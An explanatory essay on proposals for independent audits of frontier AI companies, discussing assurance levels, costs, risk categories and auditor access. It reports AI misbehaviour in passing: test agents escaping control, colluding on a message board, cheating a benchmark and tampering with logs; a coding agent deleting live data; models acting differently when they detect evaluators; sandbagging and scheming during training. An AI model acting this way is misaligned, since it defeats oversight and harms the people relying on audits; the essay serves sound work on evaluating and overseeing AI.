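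Brundage and colleagues rightly argue that the Boeing case shows why auditors must not work for the company they audit, but supporters of government inspection can use the same facts. A public authority handed over work it lacked the resources to do, and then couldn't properly supervise the people doing it. Independent auditors would have been under less pressure than Boeing's employees, but they would still have needed a regulator able to tell good work from bad. Brundage and colleagues accept this, and warn that overseers without technical expertise can become rubber stamps.

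In penetration testing, a company pays skilled outsiders to break into its computer systems, under agreed rules, and to report how they did it. The outsiders can do this and remain on good terms with the company, and they sometimes find serious holes that a good in-house team has missed. Although a successful break-in proves that a weakness exists, a failed attempt doesn't prove that there are none, because other testers or more time might have found one. Similarly, an AI auditor who finds no dangerous behaviour hasn't proved that there is none.

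Supporters of AI audits favor the comparison with financial auditing. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) points out that listed companies can't decide for themselves whether their accounts deserve a clean audit. Financial auditing shows that outsiders can routinely examine very sensitive information at thousands of companies. Financial auditors also distinguish error from fraud, which takes more aggressive methods to detect.

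Financial auditing has also failed. Enron, a US energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, wiping out thousands of jobs and pensions. According to the founding paper, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a strict audit might have put more than half of Andersen's fees from Enron at risk. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* concludes from the case that financial dependence undermines oversight. After the collapse, Congress restricted consulting by auditors and created the PCAOB to inspect them.

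These reforms applied to US-listed companies and didn't solve the problem everywhere. Wirecard, a German payments company with regularly audited accounts, collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion turned out to be missing. In the US, PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for completing checklists while missing larger problems. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. This weakness is serious because an AI company willing to mislead the public is the one that most needs an audit.

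None of these four examples isolates the effect of auditing. Aviation is safe partly because of audits and inspections, but also because of better engineering, accident investigations and criminal liability. The examples show that outsiders can scrutinize secret information, but they are weaker evidence of how much safety this adds.

### Does the case hold if AI is a normal technology?

Brundage compares AI with electricity and the internet to argue for outside audits. The comparison is a good argument for some outside checking, but a weaker one for what AVERI proposes. A laboratory that certifies a toaster examines the toaster and doesn't need to read the manufacturer's board minutes or interview its staff. To justify the access AVERI proposes, one must also argue that AI's risks depend on things no product test would reveal, such as how the company protects its models from theft and what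 it does with unreleased ones.

People who consider AI a normal technology could well accept outside audits, since financial auditors examine ordinary companies. But they could reasonably prefer a lighter audit than someone who thinks AI might kill everyone, and the founding paper allows for this by offering four levels of assurance.

Brundage's chatbot-generated scores for the scrutiny of different technologies add little to the argument. Full marks require government approval before use, so AI would fall short even under the system he prefers. He says in his launch post that the main conclusions seem robust to different ways of measuring scrutiny, and that he may do a more rigorous analysis later. He also notes that scrutiny of AI has increased quickly, from almost nothing a decade ago.

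### False comfort and unfair burdens

Brundage and colleagues cite research from several industries which found that audits make organisations' claims more credible. That credibility is a benefit only if the audit is good, because a bad audit can make people trust a company more without making its products safer.

Good AI audits are hard to do. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights nonprofit, warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* that tests that measure what assessors want to measure remain notoriously difficult to build. Models can also respond to the person testing them. In August 2026, as Krywko describes, Transluce reported that frontier models changed their behaviour depending on who they believed they were talking to, and tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average,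 but newer models no longer mention in their visible reasoning that they have recognised the person, which makes the problem harder to spot.

The founding paper responds that every audit report should state how much confidence it deserves, what it assumes and when it stops being valid. That would help careful readers, but accountants also publish the limits of their work, and much of the public still believes a clean audit rules out fraud.

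Another objection is that voluntary audits could put the most careful companies at a disadvantage, because they would spend time and money on an audit while careless rivals went straight to market. Brundage and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They hope customers will favour audited models, which would make paying for an audit an advantage, but they doubt that markets alone will be enough. Safe Superintelligence, one developer they mention, doesn't prioritise selling to outside customers, so customers have little influence over it.

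Requiring audits by law would stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones. It could also protect large developers from smaller competitors, which would find the expense harder to absorb. CDT has warned of such "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The founding paper's proposal limits this problem by covering only companies near the frontier, which already spend heavily on computing. The cost would be hardest to bear for a new company that reached the frontier cheaply.

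Careful companies have one good reason to want their rivals audited. In 2008 a Chinese company sold baby formula contaminated with melamine, and thousands of babies went to hospital. Consumers distrusted Chinese milk for at least a decade, including milk from producers that had done nothing wrong.

### Would audits change what companies do?

Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab and used to lead responsible-AI strategy at Meta, told Rubio-Licht in September 2026 that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She calls audits critical, but she also wants measurement standards, ways to tell the relevant outsiders about failed checks, compulsory fixes and a clear division of responsibility. She fears that without these, audits would become a checkbox exercise.

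New York's law on hiring tools is an example of what worries her. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check them for bias by race and sex, publish the results and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators looked at 391 employers and found published audits from 18 and notices from 13. The law was easy to avoid because employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether it covers their tool, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

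The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, could find only around 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit. It concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. Part of the problem was that an employer whose tool was found to be biased had to publish the result but could keep using the tool. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites the same law as a warning and adds that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than the public.

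Frontier AI audits would avoid some of these difficulties. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a law could hardly let each one decide whether it was covered. Their auditors would also see far more than a table of hiring rates. But under the founding paper's proposal, too, the audit itself would not oblige a company's board to fix anything, although the auditors would recommend remedies and the board would receive the full report.

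Brundage and colleagues accept most of this. They say safety requires adequate standards, incentives to follow them and evidence of whether companies do, and that an audit mainly supplies the evidence. They also point out that developers, without being legally compelled to, fixed problems that British and American government testers found before release. But these companies had invited the testers and presumably wanted to hear about problems they could fix in time. A finding that would delay a major release by six months would be a much harder test of whether evidence alone changes behaviour. A written warning might still have some effect, because a company that ignored it would struggle to plead ignorance in court after an accident.

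Rubio-Licht would go further and require a company that fails an audit to fix its model or keep it off the market. This would answer Bogen's objection but give auditors a veto over releases, which comes close to the pre-deployment approval that Brundage wants to avoid. Fines or deadlines for repairs would be a compromise. They would let a company release a model while its auditor still had objections, so they would work best for problems that can safely wait.

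## What would an audit examine?

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine risks where an AI company's action or failure to act leads directly to harm. They list four kinds: intentional misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security and emergent social phenomena. For each, auditors would judge the company against its own policies, the law and industry best practice, though few laws yet set a level of safety.

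### Four kinds of risk

**Intentional misuse** means using AI to do harm on purpose, for example to break into computers, build a weapon or defraud people. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted what it called the first reported cyber-espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Most recorded misuse is more ordinary. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near misses, added 346 cases in 2025, and 179 of them involved deepfakes (fake images, videos or recordings, usually of real people), according to TechRound (2026). An auditor would test whether a model helps with such misuse and whether the company would notice a customer who was doing it.

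**Unintended system behaviour** covers serious harm that neither the developer nor the user wanted. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit reportedly destroyed live data during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the software. In a much bigger case a year later, several models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unapproved message board. About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

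Some researchers treat loss of control over AI as a separate category. Brundage and colleagues include it here because people didn't intend the behaviour, even if the system was coherently pursuing a goal of its own.

**Information security** means protecting assets such as a model's weights, the company's research and its customers' data from theft and tampering. The founding paper cites two cases that became public in 2024: a hacker stole secrets from OpenAI, and US authorities arrested a man on charges of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. The Hugging Face attack also belongs in this category, since the agents broke into another company's systems and tried to tamper with logs to hide that they were cheating in a test. An auditor who relied on those logs would have had to ask whether the models under test could change them.

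**Emergent social phenomena** are harms that arise from people's interactions with AI systems and don't fit neatly under misuse or malfunction. Examples include emotional dependence on a chatbot, psychosis that a chatbot brings on or worsens, and encouragement of self-harm. In October 2025, Wired reported that people who said they were experiencing "AI psychosis" had asked the US Federal Trade Commission for help. These harms are hard to test for because they may build up over weeks of conversation, while most current tests cover a single use.

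Existing rules also cover social harms the least. Brundage and colleagues compared their list with the policies of seven large developers, new laws in California and New York, and the EU's code of practice. All of these fully covered information security. The company policies and the EU code covered social harms only in part, and the two state laws didn't cover them at all. An auditor who checked only for compliance could therefore ignore the harm to the people who wrote to the Commission.

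### The check against 300 incidents

To check the list for gaps, Brundage and colleagues reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, which AVERI's McGregor had presented in a 2021 paper. They report that the four categories covered everything except two groups of incidents. One group didn't involve frontier AI. Waymo's self-driving cars, for example, are very capable on the road but aren't general-purpose. The other group hadn't caused very significant harm. In one case, a machine-learning textbook cited works that apparently didn't exist.

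This supports the list less than it seems to. The paper doesn't give the size of either group, and the first may be large, because deepfakes made up more than half of the entries for 2025 and a voice-cloning program need not be general-purpose AI. The fourth category is also partly a catch-all, so few serious incidents would be expected to fall outside the list.

The AI Incident Database itself is a bigger limitation, because it collects harms from AI that is already in use. An automated classification published by MIT puts only 2% of its incidents before deployment. Daniel Atherton, who edits the database, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach him. If a company never noticed that somebody had copied its weights, or kept quiet about an internal model that misbehaved, the database would have no entry. The check therefore suggests that the list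 suits harms the public has already noticed, but auditors are also supposed to find unnoticed ones. The check would at least be easy to repeat on newer cases, since the database gained 148 entries between May and July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

### Why audit the company and not the model?

An auditor who examines only one part of a company, such as a model, may correctly find it sound but draw the wrong conclusion about the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*. They describe four ways it can happen and argue from these that audits should examine the company as a whole.

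One auditing mistake, *portfolio blindness*, is to examine only a developer's best-behaved system. A frontier developer has many systems at once. Besides the public chatbot, these may include half-trained versions, research models, previews for business partners, versions adapted for one customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than any product. The safety team has usually given the chatbot the most attention, and it is also the easiest system for an outsider to access.

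*Configuration drift* happens when the company changes the settings around a model after the test, or when the auditor tested settings that customers never had. Without changing the model's weights, the company can loosen a filter, connect the model to a new tool, give it a memory or send some users' questions to a different model. Any of these changes could make the system more dangerous while the model's name stays the same, so people might not realize that the old result no longer applies.

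Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. A model might refuse a harmful request in one chat but supply pieces of the answer in several others that each look harmless. The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked in separate sandboxes (test environments meant to isolate them) but used the message board to help one another cheat. Greenblatt writes that they found a universal cheat for their test, ExploitGym, within four hours. An auditor who watched a single agent in a single sandbox would have missed the cooperation. An auditor who examined only the model could also overstate the risk, since good controls can keep a worrying model fairly safe.

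The last is a mismatch between the security of the product and the security of the company's internal systems. A company may check its customers' identities, limit how fast they can send requests and watch for abuse, but store its model's weights on poorly protected machines. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of those safeguards. An audit of only the public interface would miss this weakness.

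These are good reasons not to treat a model test as a verdict on a company, but weaker reasons to make every audit company-wide. A hospital buying one product may learn more from a close study of that product than from a general opinion of its maker. In a company as large as Google, somebody would also have to decide which parts belong to its AI business. Brundage and colleagues accept that company-wide conclusions are hard to reach, and they allow audits of single components if the auditor explains how the component relates to the rest of the company. The lowest of their four assurance levels mainly covers one system, so most of these errors would remain possible at that level.

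### Three lenses on an invented company

Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to look at a company through three "lenses": its models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance. The example of a fictional company, Northfell, shows why one lens may not be enough.

Northfell sells a popular chatbot. Auditors test it for three weeks and report that they found no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The report is accurate, but Northfell's engineers have spent the past two months using a more capable, unreleased model. That model is much better at hacking, has no filters on its answers and can edit the company's code. Nobody told the auditors about it, perhaps because Northfell's staff didn't think of it as a product. Customers and journalists read the report as good news about Northfell.

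The *models and systems* lens covers the models, the filters and instructions around them, and safeguards such as user authentication. Auditors using it would find the gap if they asked for and received a complete list of the models in use inside and outside the company. They could then test the internal model as they tested the chatbot. If the list omitted that model, more testing of the listed systems wouldn't reveal the gap.

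The *computing hardware* lens could show that something was missing. Suppose Northfell has 10,000 AI chips, which gives it 900,000 chip-days over a 90-day quarter. Its records assign 500,000 to running the chatbot, 200,000 to training runs that the auditors know about, and 80,000 to small experiments and maintenance. That leaves 120,000 chip-days, or 13% of the total, unexplained. The auditors could then ask whether the chips had stood idle, a training run had failed or Northfell had built another model. This is a simple form of compute accounting, which is technically difficult to do properly. In less thorough audits, the auditors would probably have to trust the company's figures.

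It also works badly for small changes. If the internal model were just the chatbot with its filters switched off, creating it might take hardly any extra computing power, and a few engineers could use it without leaving a visible gap in the accounts.

Auditors would then have the best chance of finding it by examining *governance*, which covers who decides to train or release a model, who responds to incidents, how clearly the company assigns responsibility, and whether staff cut corners. Northfell's records might show a careful review before the chatbot's release but no rule requiring one before a model is used internally. In an interview, an engineer might casually mention the better model that everyone uses for coding. Examining governance also helps auditors judge other evidence. They can put more trust in a list of models if the person who compiled it had access to every team and no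 incentive to leave models out.

At Northfell, the auditors would probably need to combine the lenses. They would learn of the model from the hardware records or an interview, then test it directly to see how dangerous it was. If they never found it, a careful reader could still tell from the assumptions listed in their report that they had examined only the chatbot.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) divides the work differently, into controls on models, systems and governance. It has no separate heading for computing hardware. That may matter less for internal auditors, who can ask the team that runs the data centre, than for outside auditors, who can't be sure they have been shown everything. Brundage and colleagues don't regard internal audits as a substitute for external ones.

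### How often to check, and when a finding should lapse

Northfell could release its internal model the day after the auditors left, or connect the chatbot to a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore want checks to continue after the first report, more often for the parts of the company that change faster.

| Speed of change | Examples | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Governance, safety culture, incident response, general security | A deep review once or twice a year |
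| In steps | Training runs, releases, further training of a model, incidents | A review when the event happens |
| Constant | Behaviour of the programmers' interface, settings, patterns of use | Automatic monitoring, with alerts |

A rare change to the way a company stores its model weights could deserve more attention than a hundred small changes to its chatbot's tone. The lead auditor would have to combine the results, because a worrying alert may mean little until somebody compares it with last month's training run.

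An audit finding should remain valid only while the facts behind it remain true. Under what the founding paper calls *live certification*, each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version, its safety settings and how customers access it. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would automatically drop to a lower status or carry a warning until auditors reviewed the change. A simpler alternative is to give each certificate an expiry date. Information security certification already works somewhat like this, since companies must maintain their controls and correct weaknesses to keep their certificates.

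Deciding what counts as a material change is the hard part, and there is no agreed threshold. If every new setting triggered a review, the auditors would never finish and the company might stop making useful repairs, but if only a new model did, the company could remove an important filter and keep its certificate. An October 2025 report for the European Commission, whose authors include AVERI's adviser José Hernández-Orallo, proposes one approach, a framework that uses changes in behaviour to decide whether a modified model counts as new.

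Software can help auditors notice changes, so they depend less on the company to report them. A tool called stampr-AI checks for changes in a model's "fingerprint", the statistical pattern of its answers, through the interfaces that programmers use. But researchers have done little work on whether such methods reliably detect changes to instructions or filters, and a tool that monitors public interfaces can't detect changes to a model that only employees use. For Northfell's internal model, the auditors would still need the company to give them access to its own monitoring or tell them about updates.

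### What the proposal leaves out

The founding paper only briefly discusses open-weight models, which anyone can download, though some meet its definition of frontier AI. Auditors can get access to these models more easily, but the developer can't recall the copies if an audit goes badly or make every user keep the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues say that only part of their scheme applies to these models. The omission is large, though defensible in a first proposal. Casper, a co-author, led a separate 2025 paper on the unsolved technical problems of managing open-weight risks.

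They also leave out companies that only use another company's model. They reason that an improvement by the developer benefits every product built on the model, and that nobody can fully trust an audit of such a product unless the model itself has been audited. They still want separate checks on how hospitals, banks and others use AI.

Gartner's *The Biggest AI Audit Risk Is What You Can’t See* (2026), written for internal audit teams at companies that use AI, comes closest to an objection. It argues that the real challenge is the deployment of AI, not the technology itself, and reports that many organisations start to use AI before they fully understand the risks or have suitable controls. Gartner was not replying to AVERI, and the two positions are compatible. But its argument is a useful warning to a bank that might stop doing its own checks because its supplier passed an audit, since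 an auditor at OpenAI can't tell whether the bank has given a chatbot too much authority over customers' accounts.

Brundage and colleagues also exclude wider effects on society, such as the loss of skills as people hand over analytical work, changes to the whole economy, and the damage a power cut could do once everybody depends on AI. They limit their proposal to harm traceable to a particular company's systems, though they don't oppose audits of these wider risks. That line is hard to draw, since the proposal covers emotional dependence on chatbots but not the gradual loss of skills, and both can come from the same person using the same product every day.

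## How much confidence could an audit give, and at what cost?

An auditor who spends three weeks testing a company's chatbot and an auditor who spends three years inside the company might both report that they found no serious problems. To show readers how much such a report is worth, Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels*, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, and want every audit report to state its level. (In computer security, AAL also stands for Authenticator Assurance Level, a grade for logins. They noticed the clash only after writing most of the paper.)

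A level measures the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety. In principle, an auditor could report at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are terrible. The paper gives mostly favourable examples, on the expectation that companies will fix problems before the auditor publishes.

In practice, the levels matter most when an audit reports that a company has no dangerous model, because that conclusion is only as reliable as the search behind it. By contrast, if testers get a model to write working code for breaking into computers, they don't need two more years of access to show that it can.

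### The four levels

**AAL-1 (limited assurance)** roughly matches the best outside testing at the end of 2025. A small team examines one system. The company lets the team query several versions of it, turn safety filters on and off, and read the chain of thought and the logits (the model's raw scores for each possible next word). Brundage and colleagues call this black-box access, although that term usually covers only prompts and answers. The team also gets an organisation chart, an overview of the safeguards and written statements about how the company trained the model, and accepts most of this without checking it.

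At **AAL-2 (moderate assurance)**, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests to check that it ran them as described, and look for *sandbagging*, when a model does badly on purpose. They interview staff in safety, security, policy and product to learn whether people follow the written procedures. They also check that the model they are testing is the same one customers use.

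At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, the audit covers everything the company does except what is excluded by agreement. The lead auditor stays for years, brings in specialists, and watches major training runs and releases as they happen. The auditors can interview anyone relevant and read internal messages about safety and security. A reader who thinks the company would take any chance to cheat still wouldn't rely on an AAL-3 report when the stakes are very high.

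**AAL-4 (very high assurance)** is meant to satisfy that reader. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms control and have in mind uses such as checking that the US and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety. Several independent teams would inspect sites at short notice, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who report missing computing power. Brundage and colleagues say in the paper's summary that AAL-4 can rule out significant deception, but in the detailed description they allow that a completely new trick might work.

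| | AAL-1 | AAL-2 | AAL-3 | AAL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Queries to versions of one system; company statements | Gray-box access to key systems; internal records; staff | White-box access to all models; any process or decision | All systems, hardware and staff, with logs that reveal tampering |
| Main methods | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; some attempts to provoke failures | Repeats of company tests; extensive attacks on safeguards; interviews | Constant monitoring; compute accounting; review of major decisions | Checks built into hardware; surprise inspections; attacks on the checks themselves |
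| Who audits | One organisation or small team | Accredited organisations under a lead auditor | Several accredited auditors, whom the company doesn't pay, under an oversight body | Accredited lead auditors and subcontractors, probably with government involvement |
| Can detect | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards or paperwork | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |
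| Cannot detect | Dangers that take skill to bring out; any intentional concealment | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud; problems outside the sample | Tampering with monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties | Completely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
| Remaining assumption | The company's statements are true | The sample is representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditors | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Nobody knows a way to cheat that the designers of the checks have missed |
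| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Already possible | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

### One claim at each level

Suppose Northfell, the invented company whose engineers use a powerful internal model, announces that it has no undisclosed model more capable than its public chatbot. The claim is false, whether by mistake or on purpose.

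At AAL-1, the auditors would ask Northfell for a list of its models and a written statement that the list is complete. They could then test some of the listed models. They could report only that Northfell says it has no better model, and that they saw nothing to contradict this.

AAL-2 auditors would have a good chance of catching an honest mistake. An engineer might mention a better model in an interview, or the auditors might notice a gap in the computing records. If they found nothing, they could report that the teams and records they sampled showed no sign of such a model. But if executives had told staff to keep quiet and doctored the records, the auditors would probably miss it.

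At AAL-3, the auditors could report that they had followed every major training run since they arrived, and that the computing records ruled out a secret run above an agreed size. If that size were 50,000 chip-days, they would notice the 120,000 missing from Northfell's accounts, but they could miss a run of 5,000 that made its chatbot better at hacking. They would also find it harder to rule out a secret model trained before they arrived, since they would have to rely on older records.

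AAL-4 auditors could endorse a true version of the claim even if they assumed that Northfell had tried hard to fool them. They would still have to decide what "more capable" means, and more access wouldn't settle that. The same model may do better with more computing time or better tools, and one model may be better at hacking while another is better at biology.

### Does AAL-1 deserve to be called an audit?

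Accountants already offer two levels of confidence under ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking things other than past financial results, as Brown (2026) explains in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*. With *reasonable assurance*, the accountant gives a positive opinion, for example that a company's statement is accurate. With *limited assurance*, the accountant says only whether they found anything to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. For financial statements, accountants usually call the limited version a review and keep the word "audit" for the stronger one.

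AAL-1 resembles a review. Brundage and colleagues call it limited assurance, and their sample conclusion is that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a particular danger. Their sample conclusion for AAL-2 is positive but covers only two narrow facts: the auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues don't say which of their levels corresponds to reasonable assurance, and they acknowledge that "very high assurance" isn't well defined in the auditing literature.

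They also concede that AAL-1 work wouldn't qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields, and cite the PCAOB's standard on the duties of financial auditors. They argue that AAL-1 is still a sensible starting point because it provides better evidence than a company's self-assessment.

That is a good reason to do AAL-1 work, but a weak reason to call it an audit. Their definition of a frontier AI audit requires deep access to non-public information, while an AAL-1 team gets a limited amount and accepts much of it without verification. A company could advertise that outsiders had audited it without stating the level, and few customers would know to ask. "Review" would be a more accurate name, and AAL-1 could remain the lowest level on the scale.

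Brown objects more broadly to AI specialists trying to reinvent the assurance profession. He says accountants have already solved problems such as how to grade opinions, and warns that starting again could produce something weaker. He doesn't mention AVERI, and he writes for BABL AI, which offers its own certification for algorithm auditors. His objection applies best to AAL-1 and AAL-2, which overlap with what accountants already do, and less well to AAL-4, because accountants don't normally have to convince one government that its rival's companies are keeping a treaty.

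Brown's more important point is that auditors lack agreed criteria for judging AI systems. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent, reasonable-assurance audits of very large online platforms. Brown says the audit framework worked well, but there were hardly any criteria for how the platforms' algorithms should behave, so each firm had to develop its own. The AAL scale has the same weakness. An AAL-3 auditor could be almost certain that a company had followed its safety policy even if the policy was hopeless. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet produced detailed, widely accepted criteria for frontier AI.

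### What the levels would cost

Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. They give the same figure for AAL-3 and AAL-4, several million dollars a year, although AAL-4 would need more teams, surprise inspections and special hardware. They also consider AAL-4 infeasible today, so their estimate for it is the least reliable.

The $7.5 million that AVERI told Kahn it had raised by its launch would buy between 12 and 25 AAL-1 audits, or at most seven AAL-2 audits, one for each of the large developers whose safety policies the founding paper compares. AVERI doesn't plan to spend its money this way, but the comparison gives a sense of scale. If an AAL-3 audit cost $3 million a year, auditing all seven developers would cost $21 million a year, well below the UK AI Security Institute's £66 million budget.

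AVERI's planned budget is about $464,000 per staff member per year. At that rate, the price of an AAL-1 audit would pay for roughly 8 to 16 months of one person's work, and $1 million would pay for about 26 months. A team of six doing an AAL-2 audit for $1 million would have a little over four months to repeat the company's tests, attack its safeguards and interview its staff. Outside specialists in security or biology would cost extra, so many AAL-2 audits would probably cost more than $1 million.

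Large developers could easily afford these audits. Illinois's new audit law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). For a company just above that threshold, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue, and $5 million a year would cost 1%. The company would also need staff to answer the auditors' questions, and it is unclear whether the estimates include that time.

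Automation may make audits cheaper. But Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors may need more computing power as the consequences of missing a problem get worse, which could cancel out the savings.

### Which companies need which level, and when?

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. As an illustration, they suggest counting a company as a leader if, within the past year, it produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. They do not specify which companies should move to AAL-3 or AAL-4.

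They generally think lower levels suit cases where a mistaken audit would do less harm, and higher levels suit companies with strong incentives to cut corners. But somebody has to judge those incentives before the audit. A dishonest company could get a good result at AAL-1, which can't detect intentional concealment, and then cite it as a reason not to undergo a higher-level audit. The recommendation avoids relying on a company's reputation by basing the level on how capable its systems are.

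The forecasts in the table are hard to score. AAL-2 would require investment in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 were uncertain and assumed that "significant investments", with no amount specified, would begin soon. The forecasts also covered when each kind of audit would be possible, not when anyone would carry one out.

The AAL-2 date has passed. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) said that AI safety claims still relied entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies had chosen. "Entirely" is too strong, because government institutes also test models. The federation was also arguing for a new body to fund and accredit assessors. Still, its description suggests that the independence AAL-2 calls for had not become normal, even if such an audit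 was technically possible.

AAL-3 by early 2027 looks too optimistic, except perhaps as a first pilot. In August 2026, AVERI tested a Gemini model without seeing its weights, and Google couldn't see AVERI's questions. Google DeepMind (2026) called this the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier class" model. But the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a fast, cheap model that fits on a single chip, and MINT Research notes that the partners couldn't inspect all the code. AAL-3 auditors would need secure access to every model, for years. Better software could help with part of this, but the pilot's team found that legal agreements and code review were the main expense.

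### Do the levels measure the right things?

As audits move up the scale, they last longer, cover more of the company and give the auditors deeper access. These don't always go together, and deeper access doesn't always help. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to play the part of auditors. They varied how much of a model's internals each "auditor" could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was, which stood in for computing power. They then measured how well it did at three tasks:

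- **Estimating unfairness.** The auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. Across 1,650 small models, extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access.
- **Spotting manipulation.** The auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or swapped in its response to a different one. Here, deeper access was decisive.
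- **Detecting lies.** The auditor judged whether replies from four large language models were lies. Access to one layer of the model's internal activity was crucial, but deeper layers added little. For kinds of lie that the auditor hadn't seen in training, more access sometimes failed to help, while more computing power continued to.

These results suggest that a company unwilling to open up its model could sometimes compensate by giving auditors more queries and computing power. An AAL-1 team with a generous allowance might answer some questions as well as an AAL-2 team. But the manipulation result supports the founding paper's view that auditors need deep access to catch a company that cheats. The experiments used small models and open-weight ones rather than the most advanced systems, and didn't test the value of documents or interviews. Better methods might also achieve more than these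 auditors did with the same access.

Real reviews can also fall between levels. When METR's investigators examined the Hugging Face attack, they could read internal transcripts, but Goyal and colleagues point out that the investigators had only six days and seven questions agreed in advance. They had some of the access of a higher level but less time than a typical AAL-1 audit.

Assessments by embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, could be even harder to grade. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends that they run continuously and produce detailed reports at least every quarter, which sounds like AAL-3. But the minimum scope it proposes covers only how the company monitors its AI agents, what it allows them to do, and whether its models are aligned. An assessor could spend years on these and learn little about whether customers were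 becoming dependent on the chatbot. The founding paper, which four of GovAI's eight authors also worked on, has no rule for grading an assessment that is continuous and detailed but narrow. Brundage and colleagues call their levels "preliminary sketches" and want a body modelled on the PCAOB to define them more rigorously.

Apollo Research has proposed a separate scale for auditing training. According to MINT Research, Apollo worries that a model might scheme against its developers partway through training and then learn to hide it, so that tests of the finished model find nothing. Apollo's three tiers of access start with unfinished versions of the model, add the training data, and end with a review of how the developer responded to warning signs. On the AAL scale, auditors get samples of training data only at AAL-2 and watch training decisions as they happen only at AAL-3. Apollo thinks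 developers could begin with simple tests of unfinished models now. It has an interest in the idea because it hopes to do this work itself, but its proposal shows that auditors could start examining training before a full AAL-3 audit is possible.

Even audits at the higher levels may not check whether a company's staff understand what they are building. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) describe the scope of audits at AAL-2 and above as the most expansive they know of, but they know of no proposal to audit this understanding. (Hadfield is an AVERI adviser.) The paper cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

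Under the proposal, auditors would pick a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. The people responsible would have to explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. They wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since often nobody can. But if they didn't understand the design or how the code worked, they would have to pause the research, and hold back any release that depended on it, until they did.

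This matters especially for AAL-2, because auditors at that level depend heavily on interviews. If AI agents had built Northfell's undisclosed model during an automated experiment and an engineer had approved the results without reading them, the engineer might not know the model existed and could answer every question honestly without mentioning it.

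## Can auditors see enough without exposing secrets or being deceived?

AI companies often have good reason to protect the evidence that would best convince an outsider. A complete record of how Northfell, the invented company, trained its models would help auditors find out whether it had built any in secret, but a rival could use the same record to learn how to build them. Brundage and colleagues call this the *transparency-security trade-off*, and they consider it one of the main obstacles to AAL-3 and AAL-4.

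The idea comes from research on arms control. A country that lets inspectors count its missiles also shows where the missiles are, which would help an enemy destroy them. Inspectors who measure a nuclear warhead to confirm that it is real may learn how it works. Engineers have therefore developed instruments that measure a warhead but show inspectors only whether it passed.

An AI company's most valuable secret is usually its model weights. Its training methods are also valuable, and auditors who work for several companies could unintentionally carry ideas between them. Privacy law limits who can see certain data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some technical information. Auditors have their own secrets to protect, especially their test questions.

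### Rules for people

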